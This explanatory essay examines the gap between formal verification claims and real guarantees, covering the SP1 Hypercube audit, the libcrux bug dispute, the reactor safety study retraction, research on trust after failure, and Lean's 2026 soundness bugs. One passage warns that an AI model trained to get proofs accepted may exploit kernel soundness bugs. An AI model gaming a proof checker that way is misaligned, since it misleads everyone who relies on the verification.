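A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory problem about 90 minutes after the report, and the team adopted it within roughly three hours of the report. The remaining mismatch between the definition and the compiled code took five days to remove.

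### Counting the gaps

Leaving out CompCert's crashes, the attacks on verified software found 26 bugs.

| Software | Wrong specification | False assumption | Unproved part | Faulty proof or checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems | 2 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| lean-zip and Lean's runtime | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2** | **3** | **18** | **3** |

About two thirds of the bugs were in unproved parts. The three under "faulty proof or checker" were all in tools around the prover, and none of the 26 involved a kernel accepting a false proof. Several of the shim-layer bugs could also count as false assumptions, but faulty proofs would still be rare if they were reclassified.

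The table probably understates how common wrong specifications are. Random tests are good at finding crashes, and comparing compilers works only because C has a standard they should all follow. Neither method reveals a requirement that everyone forgot to write down. Specification errors showed up more often when people had an outside standard to check against. Intel's engineers blamed specifications for three of the five bugs that escaped verification in the Core i7, and more than a tenth of the AI-written Dafny programs in *Verified but Vacuous* passed verification but failed hidden tests.

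Kernel bugs are rare in this table because it covers software whose developers wanted their proofs to be right. Someone who receives a proof from a stranger, or from an AI model trained to get proofs accepted, can't assume it was written with the same aim. The 2026 searches found at least a dozen soundness bugs in Rocq and Lean within six months, so kernel bugs matter much more when whoever wrote the proof may be trying to exploit them.

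## What happens when a public claim goes further than the proof?

In October 2025 the company Succinct Labs announced that it had formally verified 62 machine instructions in Lean. An auditor read the theorems the following spring and found complete, correct proofs for 51 of them. Lean's kernel had worked correctly, but it checks only the theorems submitted to it, not public claims about them.

### What Succinct announced

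Succinct's product, SP1 Hypercube, lets someone run a program and produce a short cryptographic proof that they ran it correctly. Other people can check this proof instead of running the program again, which could save a blockchain such as Ethereum a lot of repeated work. Each cryptographic proof is about one run of one program, whereas the Lean proofs are about SP1 itself.

Programs reach SP1 as instructions for RISC-V, an open standard for processors. SP1 records each step of a run as a row of numbers in a table, and a set of equations accepts or rejects the row. In words, a typical theorem is:

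*If a row (other than padding) satisfies the equations for addition and matches the machine's state before the step, then the state after the step is the one that RISC-V requires.*

Cryptographers call this property soundness, meaning that SP1 can't accept a wrong addition. Equations that rejected every row would therefore be sound. The project didn't try to prove the converse, completeness, which would mean that SP1 accepts every correct addition.

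Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* claimed "correctness" for "the entire core", and most readers would take correctness to include both properties. Otherwise the post was fairly open about its limits. It listed Lean's kernel, the tool that extracted the equations from SP1's source code, and the formal version of the RISC-V standard as assumptions. It also warned that nobody had yet proved that memory stays consistent, and that the proofs assumed that the machinery linking the tables works. Without proofs of those parts, even 62 perfect theorems would cover only single steps, not a whole run.

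A careful reader could therefore learn that the verification was partial, but not that some instructions on the list had no theorem.

### Eleven instructions

Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, compared the announcement with the Lean files on behalf of the Ethereum Foundation, which had supported the project. The 11 instructions that fell short did so in different ways.

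| Problem | Instructions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous proof | SLTI | 1 |
| No theorem | LUI, AUIPC, LD | 3 |
| Unfinished proof | LB, LBU | 2 |
| Unfinished proof and wrong specification | LH, LHU, LW, LWU | 4 |
| Assumption that excludes valid inputs | JALR | 1 |

SLTI compares a register with a constant and records whether the register is smaller. SP1 handles it in the same table as SLTU, a comparison for unsigned numbers. A row for SLTI must have 1 in column 31, and a row for SLTU must have 0 there. Someone copied text from the SLTU part of the file and left in a line declaring that the row was an SLTU row. Lean automatically adds such declarations to later theorems, so the SLTI theorem became, in part:

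*If column 31 = 0 and column 31 = 1, then SP1 executes SLTI as RISC-V requires.*

Substituting one value for the other gives 0 = 1, so from the same assumptions one could also prove in Lean that SP1 always gets SLTI wrong.

SP1's equations for SLTI turned out to be right, and the intended theorem was straightforward to prove once someone had removed the stray line. The vacuous proof therefore hid no bug, but it gave no protection either, because a later change could have broken SLTI and the proof would still have passed.

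For LUI, AUIPC and LD, the files contained the extracted equations but no theorem to check. The six unfinished proofs are for instructions that load data from memory. They depend on lemmas marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean lets people keep working past a placeholder, but anyone who checked the load theorems' dependencies would have seen it listed. The same check would have found nothing wrong with SLTI.

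Four of the six also had the wrong specification. LH, for example, should load two bytes, but its specification described loading one. If memory holds the bytes 44 and 1, LH should return 44 + 1 × 256 = 300, but the specification gives 44. Gunton points out that finishing these proofs would have meant proving the wrong thing. Finishing them might well have been impossible, because if SP1 really does load two bytes, a theorem that it behaves as though it loaded one is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would have got stuck and presumably noticed why.

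Most of the shortfall was in Succinct's own work. The security firm Nethermind was contracted for only the 41 arithmetic and logic instructions, and 40 of those had good proofs. Succinct handled the other 21 itself and had good proofs for 11. The vacuous proof and the wrong specifications are mistakes that are easy to make and hard to spot. The three missing theorems are less excusable, since someone could have found them in an afternoon by comparing the list of 62 instruction names with the list of theorems.

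### A jump to address 1005

The audit began with a bug that a standard test had exposed. The RISC-V community maintains a suite of tests that compare a processor's behaviour with a reference model. SP1 failed two of the 64 that applied to it. One tested FENCE, an instruction that SP1 had never implemented and Succinct had never claimed to have verified. The other tested JALR, which was on the list of 62.

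The JALR instruction adds a constant to the number in a register, sets the lowest bit of the sum to 0, and jumps to the resulting address. If the register holds 1000 and the constant is 5, the sum is 1005 and the jump goes to 1004. SP1 left out the step that clears the lowest bit. It kept 1005, then checked that the address was a multiple of 4, as instruction addresses in SP1 have to be. The check failed and the program that generates cryptographic proofs crashed, although 1004 was a valid address. SP1's designers had left the same step out of the equations, the code that fills in the table, and the code that runs the program, so comparing these with one another would not have revealed the error.

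The Lean theorem about JALR included this assumption:

*(register + constant) is a multiple of 4*

That excludes 1005, so the theorem didn't apply to the input that caused the crash. According to a comment next to the assumption, it was unproved and the equations in a newer version of SP1 would imply it. Gunton leaves JALR out of the 51 for this reason, but also considers the bug outside the scope of the verification because SP1 was rejecting a valid run, not accepting an invalid one. If someone had removed the assumption by deriving it from those equations, the theorem would have been fully proved without the extra condition, but SP1 would still have crashed on 1005.

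Compilers almost never produce such jumps, so few users would have encountered the bug by chance. An attacker might have used such a jump to stop a service from producing proofs. Succinct promptly acknowledged the report and fixed JALR in its next release.

After learning about JALR, Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks had an AI agent list every theorem in the project with its assumptions and judge whether those assumptions were reasonable for RISC-V. The agent found the vacuous proof and the wrong specifications, which Gunton thinks a person reading through the assumptions would have missed.

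Gunton credits the announcement with stating assumptions but writes that it contained "significant misleading statements", partly because it was simplified for a general audience and partly through honest error. That seems fair. Proofs for 51 instructions of a commercial system, against the official specification, were a considerable achievement, and announcing only those 51 would have impressed nearly as many people.

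### "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library"

The dispute about libcrux, a cryptographic library by the company Cryspen, was much angrier. The library's published page carries the tagline "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library". Below the tagline, Cryspen describes the software as pre-release and asks anyone planning to use it in production to get in touch first. The messaging app Signal was already relying on some of Cryspen's code.

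Kobeissi, who works at the security firm Symbolic Software, counted 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages to someone's public key. Nine were in unverified code. One of them made real messages fail to decrypt in Signal.

Another flaw was in the counter that hpke-rs uses to number its messages so that it never encrypts two of them in the same way. The counter had only 32 bits, so after 2<sup>32</sup> messages, or about 4.3 billion, it silently returned to 0 and the numbers began to repeat, with much the same consequences as in the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an entry in a public database of faults in Rust software, rates this as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Most applications would never send that many messages on a single connection, which would take 50 days at a thousand messages a second.

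Two more bugs were in the code that checks signatures made with ML-DSA, a new post-quantum standard. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) explains that every number in a certain part of the signature must be below a limit, which is 130,994 in the smallest version of ML-DSA. A programmer had doubled one term, which set the limit at 262,066. But the format can't represent numbers above 131,072, so no signature could fail the check. A dishonest signer could make signatures that libcrux accepted and other software rejected.

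These are ordinary programming errors, and proofs about other parts of the library could not have caught them. A more striking example is Bertie, Cryspen's implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Researchers had used Bertie for work on formal verification, but Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) reports that its client never checked who had issued a server's certificate or which website it was for. Bertie would therefore accept a certificate that an impostor had made. Proofs that the handshake keeps a secret between two parties can be correct even when the user is sharing that secret with the wrong party.

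Some of this code can't have been in serious use, though. The same audit found that a Cryspen add-on for another TLS library rejected about 75% of valid signatures of a very common type. The add-on accepted only signatures made of two 32-byte numbers, but the standard format adds an extra byte to any number whose first bit is 1. Each number has an even chance of starting with a 1, so both fit in 32 bytes only a quarter of the time. Anyone browsing the web with the add-on would have noticed within minutes.

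### Bhargavan's reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February 2026, a week after Symbolic Software published its first findings. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) argues that proof removes whole classes of bugs, such as buffer overflows and forgotten carries in long arithmetic, from large parts of a program. Reviewers can then concentrate on what remains.

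He had good evidence for this from HACL*, an older library he helped build, which Firefox and Linux use. Its 245,000 lines of verified source code produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and it also includes about 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years its developers twice found a mistake in a specification, but more often users found bugs in the unverified C. Fonseca and colleagues had found the same pattern in verified distributed systems, though this account comes from one of HACL*'s own developers.

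Bhargavan also wrote that verified software can still have bugs, and that Cryspen's repositories documented which modules and properties it had proved. He accepted that people in his position should resist simplifying their guarantees to reach a larger audience, and said the company had begun revising its documentation that week. He mentioned two recent bugs in libcrux, both in unverified code, and added, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code".

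Symbolic Software published three bugs the same day, all in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys. The title of its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* refers to CE Labs, a company that Cryspen spun off later, in June.

The simplest of the three concerns rounding. ML-KEM works with whole numbers below 3,329. To save space it compresses them to a few bits, and later it expands them again. Expanding a number x that has d bits means multiplying it by 3,329, dividing by 2<sup>d</sup> and rounding to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually do the rounding by adding half the divisor first and then dropping the fraction:

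*Correct: (3329 × x + 2<sup>d−1</sup>) / 2<sup>d</sup>*

*Cryspen's specification: (3329 × x + 1664) / 2<sup>d</sup>*

The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down. It belongs in the formula for compression, which divides by 3,329, but somebody had also used it in the formula for decompression. When d is 1 and x is 0, the specification gives 1664/2 = 832, but the right answer is 0.

Symbolic Software also went slightly too far when it wrote that the specification disagreed with the standard on every input at all the sizes ML-KEM uses. At 11 bits, the largest size, the two formulas disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, and zero correctly expands to zero.

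Elsewhere, the encryption specification left out a step that converts a polynomial back from a transformed state, so it added two quantities in different forms, like adding miles to kilometres. The third fault was a lemma that 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095, are always 0 or 1. A developer had apparently copied it from the lemma for 1-bit numbers.

A fourth fault appeared a week later in the specifications for ML-DSA. A function that should have multiplied x by y instead multiplied x by itself, so 3 times 5 came out as 9.

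### Were there bugs in the verified code?

None of the four faults made libcrux compute anything incorrectly. The program itself rounded correctly, included the missing conversion and multiplied x by y. The faults don't contradict Bhargavan's statement if "verified code" means only the code that runs on people's phones and servers. But specifications and proofs are what distinguish verified code from other code, and if the term includes them, his statement was already false when he made it.

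Correct code doesn't satisfy a wrong specification, so if anyone had run a full proof that the encryption code met its specification, the proof should have failed and exposed the mistakes. Symbolic Software found that the build settings made F*, the language in which Cryspen writes its proofs, accept the relevant modules without checking them. By default, the settings also skipped modules with slow proofs, including the one with the false lemma, and no automated process in the repository ever changed that. Yet Cryspen's public status table had "yes" under correctness for these modules. Bhargavan had written that the company must re-verify all the code before accepting any change, but it evidently wasn't doing so for these modules.

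So the code was correct because the programmers had been careful. In one file, a programmer had correctly described the conversion in an English comment, a few lines above a formal statement that omitted it.

The multiplication fault is harder to judge. Symbolic Software concluded that the false definition undermined every proof about the version of ML-DSA for modern Intel-type processors. That is probably too harsh, because the solver was never given the faulty definition. It used separate statements that described ordinary multiplication, as the processor performs it. Correcting the definition would make it agree with those statements, and proofs that never used it should remain valid. But this is still a poor basis for a guarantee, because Cryspen had assumed the statements without proving them, and they contradicted a definition that the solver merely happened not to use.

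### Advisories and interests

The two companies also argued over how to report bugs. Symbolic Software says that it submitted four public fixes and that Cryspen closed them, blocked the firm on GitHub, called its conduct irresponsible, and then applied the fixes without credit. In its *Security Policy*, Cryspen asks people to report vulnerabilities privately and warns that it will close public submissions that don't comply. This rule is reasonable because a public fix can reveal a bug to attackers before users have updated. But Bhargavan mentioned in reply that the company was still clarifying its reporting policy that week, so the rule may be newer than Symbolic Software's submissions.

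The complaint about credit is at least partly out of date. Cryspen (2026) published an advisory on 13 February, last edited in March, that names Kobeissi as the first to report two of the hpke-rs bugs. The March fixes to ML-DSA also credit the discoverer. Symbolic Software complained on 7 March that RustSec had no entries for the most severe bugs. RustSec now has an entry for the counter bug and another, *Missing Check for All-Zero X25519 Shared Secret* (2026), for a check that the encryption standard requires and hpke-rs lacked. Both entries are dated early February but were last edited on 24 March, so they may have been published after the complaint.

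Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. Symbolic Software sells security audits, and in May it released a rival to hpke-rs. Cryspen earns its money from verification, and *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) describes the company's future business as building verification tools for others. Readers don't have to trust either company about the faults, since the source code is public and anyone can check that 1664/2 is 832, not 0.

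### How scope gets lost

Kobeissi uses the term "verification theatre" for the gap between what a project claims to have verified and what it has verified. The term suggests a performance put on for an audience, but most of the evidence points to ordinary mistakes. The stray SLTU line was a copying mistake, and so, apparently, were the wrong rounding constant, the false lemma about 12-bit numbers and the multiplication of x by itself. Cryspen also warned, on the same page as its tagline, that libcrux wasn't ready for general use, and Succinct published the files that showed its list was wrong.

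Instead, each summary dropped a condition that the previous one had contained. For the libcrux module with the false lemma, the build settings skipped the proof, and a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax", meaning only loosely checked. The status table listed it as "yes", and the tagline described the whole library as formally verified. For JALR, the Lean theorem applied if the sum was a multiple of 4, but the announcement listed "JALR" without that condition, and the claim above the list covered the entire core. The people promoting lean-zip dropped its one-gigabyte limit in the same way.

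Honest mistakes of this kind still tend to favour the product, because nobody inside a company has much reason to look for claims that go further than the proof. If Succinct had listed 40 instructions after proving 51, Nethermind or one of Succinct's own engineers would have had a reason to complain.

Outsiders could have looked. Succinct's files were public for seven months before the audit appeared, and the wrong rounding constant had been in Cryspen's repository for a year and a half. But reading a theorem takes far more knowledge than reading an announcement. A developer choosing a library, or an investor in a blockchain, can understand "62 instructions" immediately. To understand the theorem about addition, they need to know Lean, RISC-V and the meaning of SP1's columns, which Gunton says no single document defines. For instance, a reader has to work out from generated code that column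 33 marks a row as real. Gunton adds that many technical people regard formal verification as the final tool that makes other checks unnecessary, so the people least able to read the theorem may also be the most likely to stop testing because of it.

Kobeissi's comparison of libcrux with Amazon's cryptographic library suggests that gaps like these don't have to mislead anyone. He found the same types of failure in the verified parts of Amazon's library, but the two projects differed significantly in how systematically they documented the limits, whether they ran the proofs automatically as the code changed, and how clearly they told people what the proofs covered. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, an earlier paper about Amazon's proofs, states plainly that they cover only inputs of certain fixed lengths, chosen to exercise every branch of the code. Readers of the paper can therefore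 see that the guarantee is much narrower than "formally verified" suggests.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), a recent announcement from Google DeepMind, reports that AI agents proved important security properties of Signal's own protocol library, down to the machine code. Its abstract gives the length of both the proofs, about 6.5 million lines, and the specifications and processor description that people have to trust, about 26,000 lines. The trusted part is only 0.4% as long as the proofs, but a person reading it at ten seconds a line would still need about 72 hours.

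## Do public failures reduce trust in formal methods?

A customer who learns that a "formally verified" product has failed may lose trust in the product, in the company that made it, or in formal verification itself. Customers can replace a cryptographic library they no longer trust, but if they give up on formal verification, they lose one of the best ways of keeping faults out of software. People who warn about overclaims usually worry about trust in formal verification, but most of the good evidence concerns trust in products and the people who vouch for them.

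### What one failure does to a strong claim

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, explains why a strong claim costs so much when it fails. Suppose a buyer is 90% sure that a company's claim about its product is honest. If the claim is honest, the product fails in 0.1% of uses. If it is inflated, the product fails in 10% of uses. The buyer tries the product once, and it fails:

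*P(honest | failure) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 8%*

Now suppose the company had admitted to a failure rate of 5%, and nothing else is different:

*P(honest | failure) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 82%*

The same reasoning gives the buyer's confidence after a success, and the failure rate the buyer should expect in future.

| | Company claims 0.1% | Company claims 5% |
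|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the claim at first | 90% | 90% |
| Confidence after one success | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| Confidence after one failure | 8% | 82% |
| Expected failure rate at first | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| Expected failure rate after one failure | 9.2% | 5.9% |

A strong claim makes a product look much better at first, which is why companies make such claims. But after one failure, a buyer who heard the strong claim expects more trouble than a buyer who heard a modest one, and a single success afterward restores almost none of the lost trust.

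Hearing about a failure should usually reduce a buyer's trust less than seeing one. If a product fails 0.1% of the time, as its maker claims, and a thousand customers each use it once, there is a 63% chance that it fails for at least one of them. Someone who hears only that it failed for somebody should still be about 85% confident in the claim. But if a company says its product cannot fail, a single failure anywhere refutes the claim.

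A failure is evidence against formal methods only if it is more likely when proofs don't work than when they do. A bug in unverified code is equally likely either way, so it shouldn't change confidence in proofs. But a buyer who thinks "formally verified" covers the whole product may reasonably conclude that a proof has failed. Experiments are needed to test whether people actually react this way.

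### Confident witnesses who get something wrong

The best-known experiments are about courtroom witnesses. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested whether a mistake damages a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's. Forty-eight students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript (Jarrett, 2007, *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*). The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain, and in half the versions the witness wrongly said that a thief had left a room an hour and a half before the victim said he had.

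Readers found the confident witness more credible than the hesitant one if the witness made no mistake, but less credible if the witness made one. A hesitant witness who made a mistake was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made none.

In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and a hesitant one. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. They then found the hesitant one more credible, even though the mistake was unrelated to the accident. A company that makes a confident mistake about one part of its software might similarly lose credibility about the other parts.

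These results fit the Bayesian calculation well, but the first experiment had only about 12 readers per version. Later work had similar results. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two more experiments with opposing witnesses, and found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. People wanted witnesses to be confident only when they had good reason to be. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults trusted informants less when their confidence poorly predicted their accuracy, while children aged five and six did not. Largely the same researchers did all this work, so an independent replication would be useful.

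The experiments measured trust in a speaker, which is closest to trust in a company. Trust in proof would correspond to trust in eyewitness testimony generally, and the experiments didn't measure whether one bad witness damaged that.

### Giving up on the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) directly studied people's trust in mathematical products. In the first study, 361 people in a university laboratory used business students' application data to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data, with smaller errors on average. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the right answers. Others made 15 predictions of their own, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

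Afterwards they rated their confidence from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| What participants saw first | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own predictions | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's predictions | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Participants' confidence in the model fell by about half a point after they saw its mistakes, but their confidence in themselves did not fall significantly after they saw their own larger mistakes. Participants who had watched the model were also less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform them.

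The largest of the five studies, with 1,036 people online, used a different task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. The model's average error was about half that of the participants, but people were still less likely to bet on it after seeing it perform. The effect was modest. Among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to get a rank exactly right, 63% bet on it if they hadn't seen it perform and 55% if they had.

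In the same study, participants who had seen no predictions expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only six. Even those who had seen it make predictions expected about 15. People can therefore expect far too much of a mathematical method without any advertisement promising perfection, and careful wording by its makers may not fully prevent disappointment.

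Other experiments found limits to the effect. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, participants read about the past errors of an AI forecaster or a human one, and their aversion to the AI disappeared as its reported error got smaller. In three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. People seem to dislike being stuck with a method that makes visible mistakes, but not to reject it outright.

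It's hard to say how much of this applies to verified software. A forecasting model is slightly wrong nearly every time, whereas a verified library may work for years and then fail once. The participants also chose between one model and one person. They might have rejected that model while still trusting statistics, so the experiments measure trust in a particular product rather than in the method behind it.

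### What engineers complain about

Surveys of engineers come closer to measuring trust in formal methods. If public failures had put many people off these methods, some of them should say so when asked about obstacles to using them.

In 2009 Woodcock and colleagues published a survey of 62 industrial projects that had used formal methods. Respondents reported better quality than with other techniques in about 92% of the projects, and worse quality in none. But the respondents had all gone through with a project, so the survey could hardly have included anyone who had lost trust in formal methods and stayed away.

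Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed 216 professionals in Europe and North America, in what they describe as the largest study of its kind. Respondents intended to use formal methods more than they had before, which suggests that they found the methods useful, but they also found them hard to use. The main challenges were skills, education and scaling the methods to large systems. Gleirscher and Marmsoler say their results agree strongly with those of a 1993 survey, published a year before the Pentium bug became public. The main complaints therefore seem to have stayed much the same through decades that included several famous failures.

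*Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* covered a smaller group in American aerospace, where a failure can kill hundreds of people. It was based on interviews with 31 people at nine organisations, including Boeing, NASA and the FAA. The three biggest categories of barrier were education, tools and the industrial environment, such as contracts, schedules and changes of staff. Eighteen of the 31 said their organisation's use of formal methods had grown over the previous five years, and only two said it had shrunk. Respondents wanted someone to collect and publish evidence of the benefits, so they may have had sceptical colleagues, but this doesn't show that past failures caused the scepticism.

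Specialists have reservations too. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) got answers from 130 of the 170 leading experts it invited. When asked whether it is possible to design trustworthy systems without formal methods, 38% said "definitely" or "probably", and many of the others were thinking only of complex systems. Garavel and colleagues thought the field was at a turning point because companies were moving their experts to other work, especially AI, and universities were cutting courses that students probably found too difficult. They didn't attribute either trend to public failures.

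The surveys consistently point to cost and difficulty, and they give little support to the idea that broken promises keep most engineers from using formal methods. They don't rule out damage from failures, though. Engineers who have given up on formal methods are unlikely to spend an hour answering questions about them, and people may say "we lack the skills" about a method they wouldn't trust anyway.

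### "Exhaustively testable pseudo-code"

Amazon's experience suggests that formal methods do have an image problem, though a slightly different one. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) reports that the company's engineers began using TLA+ in 2011. TLA+ is a language for describing a system's design precisely. A program called a model checker then searches the behaviours the design allows, within limits the engineers choose, for one that breaks a requirement. It found a data-loss bug in the design of the DynamoDB database. The bug had got past design reviews, code reviews and testing, and the shortest sequence of events that produced it had 35 steps.

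When the engineers introduced TLA+ to colleagues, they at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof". Instead, they spoke of debugging designs and described TLA+ as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code". They also avoided explaining that TLA stands for Temporal Logic of Actions, because they thought this would make the language sound more complicated than it is.

They avoided those words because of a widespread view that formal methods are impractical. They didn't say that colleagues remembered VIPER or felt let down by proofs. They also didn't explain where the view came from. Decades of inflated promises may have contributed, since a method sold as perfect looks impractical once people find out how much work it takes. The colleagues changed their minds once TLA+ had found serious bugs in systems they were building, so their distrust can't have been very deep.

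### A reactor study loses its summary

The best-documented case of a method losing trust and regaining it comes from nuclear power, though the method was a risk model rather than a proof. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, started a large study of the chance of a serious reactor accident, led by MIT engineering professor Norman Rasmussen. Earlier studies had estimated alarming consequences for the worst accidents, and the commission had no credible figures to show how unlikely those accidents were.

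Rasmussen's team used fault trees. An analyst starts with a disaster, such as the loss of cooling water, and works backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If a reactor has two backup pumps, and each fails to start one time in 100, both fail one time in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. Now suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance that the same botched maintenance job has disabled both:

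*1/10,000 + 1/1,000 = 11/10,000*

The risk is eleven times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Shared causes are hard to list and even harder to quantify.

The final report came out in October 1975 with an executive summary for the public. By then Congress had split up the old commission, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was in charge. In its press release, the NRC said that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident.

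Critics objected, and Congressman Morris Udall asked for a review. A panel under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in September 1978. It praised the method and considered the study the most complete available picture of reactor accidents. It couldn't tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), an NRC history named after the study's document number, adds that the panel thought the study had dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error. The panel was hardest on the executive summary, which it called a poor description of the report and open to misuse.

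On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew all past endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. It also said that it "supports the extended use of probabilistic risk assessment", the method the study had used. Staff could use the method to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but could not treat the study's probabilities as the main basis for a decision.

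Newspapers left most of that out. *The New York Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study". The NRC told one correspondent that it had accepted the Lewis report but had not withdrawn its support for the study, according to a catalogue entry it released decades later (NRC, 2024).

Within days, four guests discussed the news on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, and drew different conclusions about the reactors, the regulator and the method. Lewis said that reactors were no less safe than before, but that people were less sure how safe they were, and he wanted the NRC to use the method much more widely. Udall trusted the regulator more because it had admitted overconfidence in its retraction, but he doubted that anyone could calculate the safety of so complicated a machine. John Taylor of Westinghouse, which built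 reactors, said their safety depended on older engineering standards that the study hadn't changed. Henry Kendall, a physicist and critic of the industry, said that the claim that reactors were "proven safe" had collapsed, and that some of them should shut down.

### Three Mile Island

The retraction hurt probabilistic risk assessment inside the NRC, even though its wording supported the method. Tom Murley, a senior official, recalled that it "had a chilling effect on the staff". In *The Reactor Safety Study*, NRC historian Thomas Wellock writes that the method was dead for two months.

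On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The main cooling pumps stopped, the backup pumps didn't work because of a maintenance error, and a relief valve stuck open, so the reactor slowly lost its water. Operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps they needed. Before the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, engineers had worried mainly about large pipes bursting. The study had found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the danger than people had thought, and predicted that the reactor building would contain most of the damage. It hadn't predicted the exact sequence of events, and had examined a different make of reactor.

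Two official inquiries into the accident recommended wider use of risk assessment. The General Accounting Office's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1985), a review for Congress, counted at least 18 more such studies of reactors completed between 1975 and 1983. By 1982 the NRC's chairman considered the method important to licensing and to the design of new reactors, and in 1995 the agency adopted a policy of using it more in all regulatory matters.

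The trust that returned was more selective. Even in 1985, the auditors warned the NRC not to base any decision mainly on the final risk figure, but they praised the method for uncovering faults that engineers could fix. At one plant, for example, the utility discovered that the failure of either of two relays would disable an emergency power system.

This is evidence that an overclaim can damage a sound method, but the damage is hard to estimate. The auditors found that the NRC had made little use of risk assessment before Three Mile Island, so the retraction mostly discouraged plans to use it. The recovery depended partly on luck. If the next serious accident had started with a fire or an earthquake, which the study had handled badly, people might have taken it as proof that the critics were right. The American Nuclear Society's article *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* notes that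 the method's eventual success has made histories of it read as if that success were inevitable.

### Lean after its summer of bugs

Lean's soundness bugs of July and August 2026 are a more direct test because the failure was in the proof system itself. If public failures quickly destroy trust in formal methods, we would expect people to have started abandoning Lean.

There is no sign that the public failures reduced trust in formal methods. Lean FRO's *About*, a page from the non-profit that develops Lean, lists the developments that followed. In August, OpenAI supplied Lean certificates with its progress on ten research problems in mathematics, and Anthropic did the same for results related to the Riemann zeta function. In September, Anthropic announced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped establish a better bound on gaps between prime numbers, which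 also had a Lean version.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of these projects must have been under way before July, and nobody would abandon a proof of millions of lines over a bug that developers fixed within days. Amazon's donation, the largest in the organisation's history, came in July and may have come before the bugs were public. Lean FRO has reported more than 250,000 installations of Lean's editor extensions, but a running total can't show whether anyone stopped using Lean.

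People can also keep using a tool they trust less. Lean has a library of more than 270,000 theorems, so switching to another tool would take a lot of work, and its rival Rocq had just had seven soundness bugs. The developers' plans for the following six months suggest that they now rely less on any single kernel. Lean FRO (2026) wants checking by outside programs to become routine for every user instead of "an expert-only activity". New commands will recheck a finished proof with the official kernel, an alternative, or every kernel that comes with Lean. Users will also be able to build a project without any kernel check and run the check separately, so they can see what each step guarantees.

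Trust in one program fell, which was reasonable, but trust in checking proofs by machine held up. To some extent, the same happened elsewhere. Chip makers expanded their use of proof after 1994, and bank regulators supervised models more closely after 2008 instead of banning them.

### How much erosion has anyone shown?

Good evidence shows that a confident claim makes a failure more damaging to whoever made the claim, and that people give up on a mathematical product after seeing its mistakes. Regulators showed after the 737 MAX crashes that trust in an institution can drop within days. The evidence for lasting damage to trust in a method is weaker. The reactor study is the clearest case, and the worst of the damage it found lasted two months.

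However, most of the people in these examples were insiders. NRC staff, chip designers and Lean users can find out which part failed, and many of them depend on the method for their work. Someone who reads only a headline about a bug in a verified program can't easily find out what failed, and is more likely to blame proof itself. Nobody seems to have measured how such readers react, though Hacker News comments on lean-zip suggest that some of them conclude that proof is worthless.

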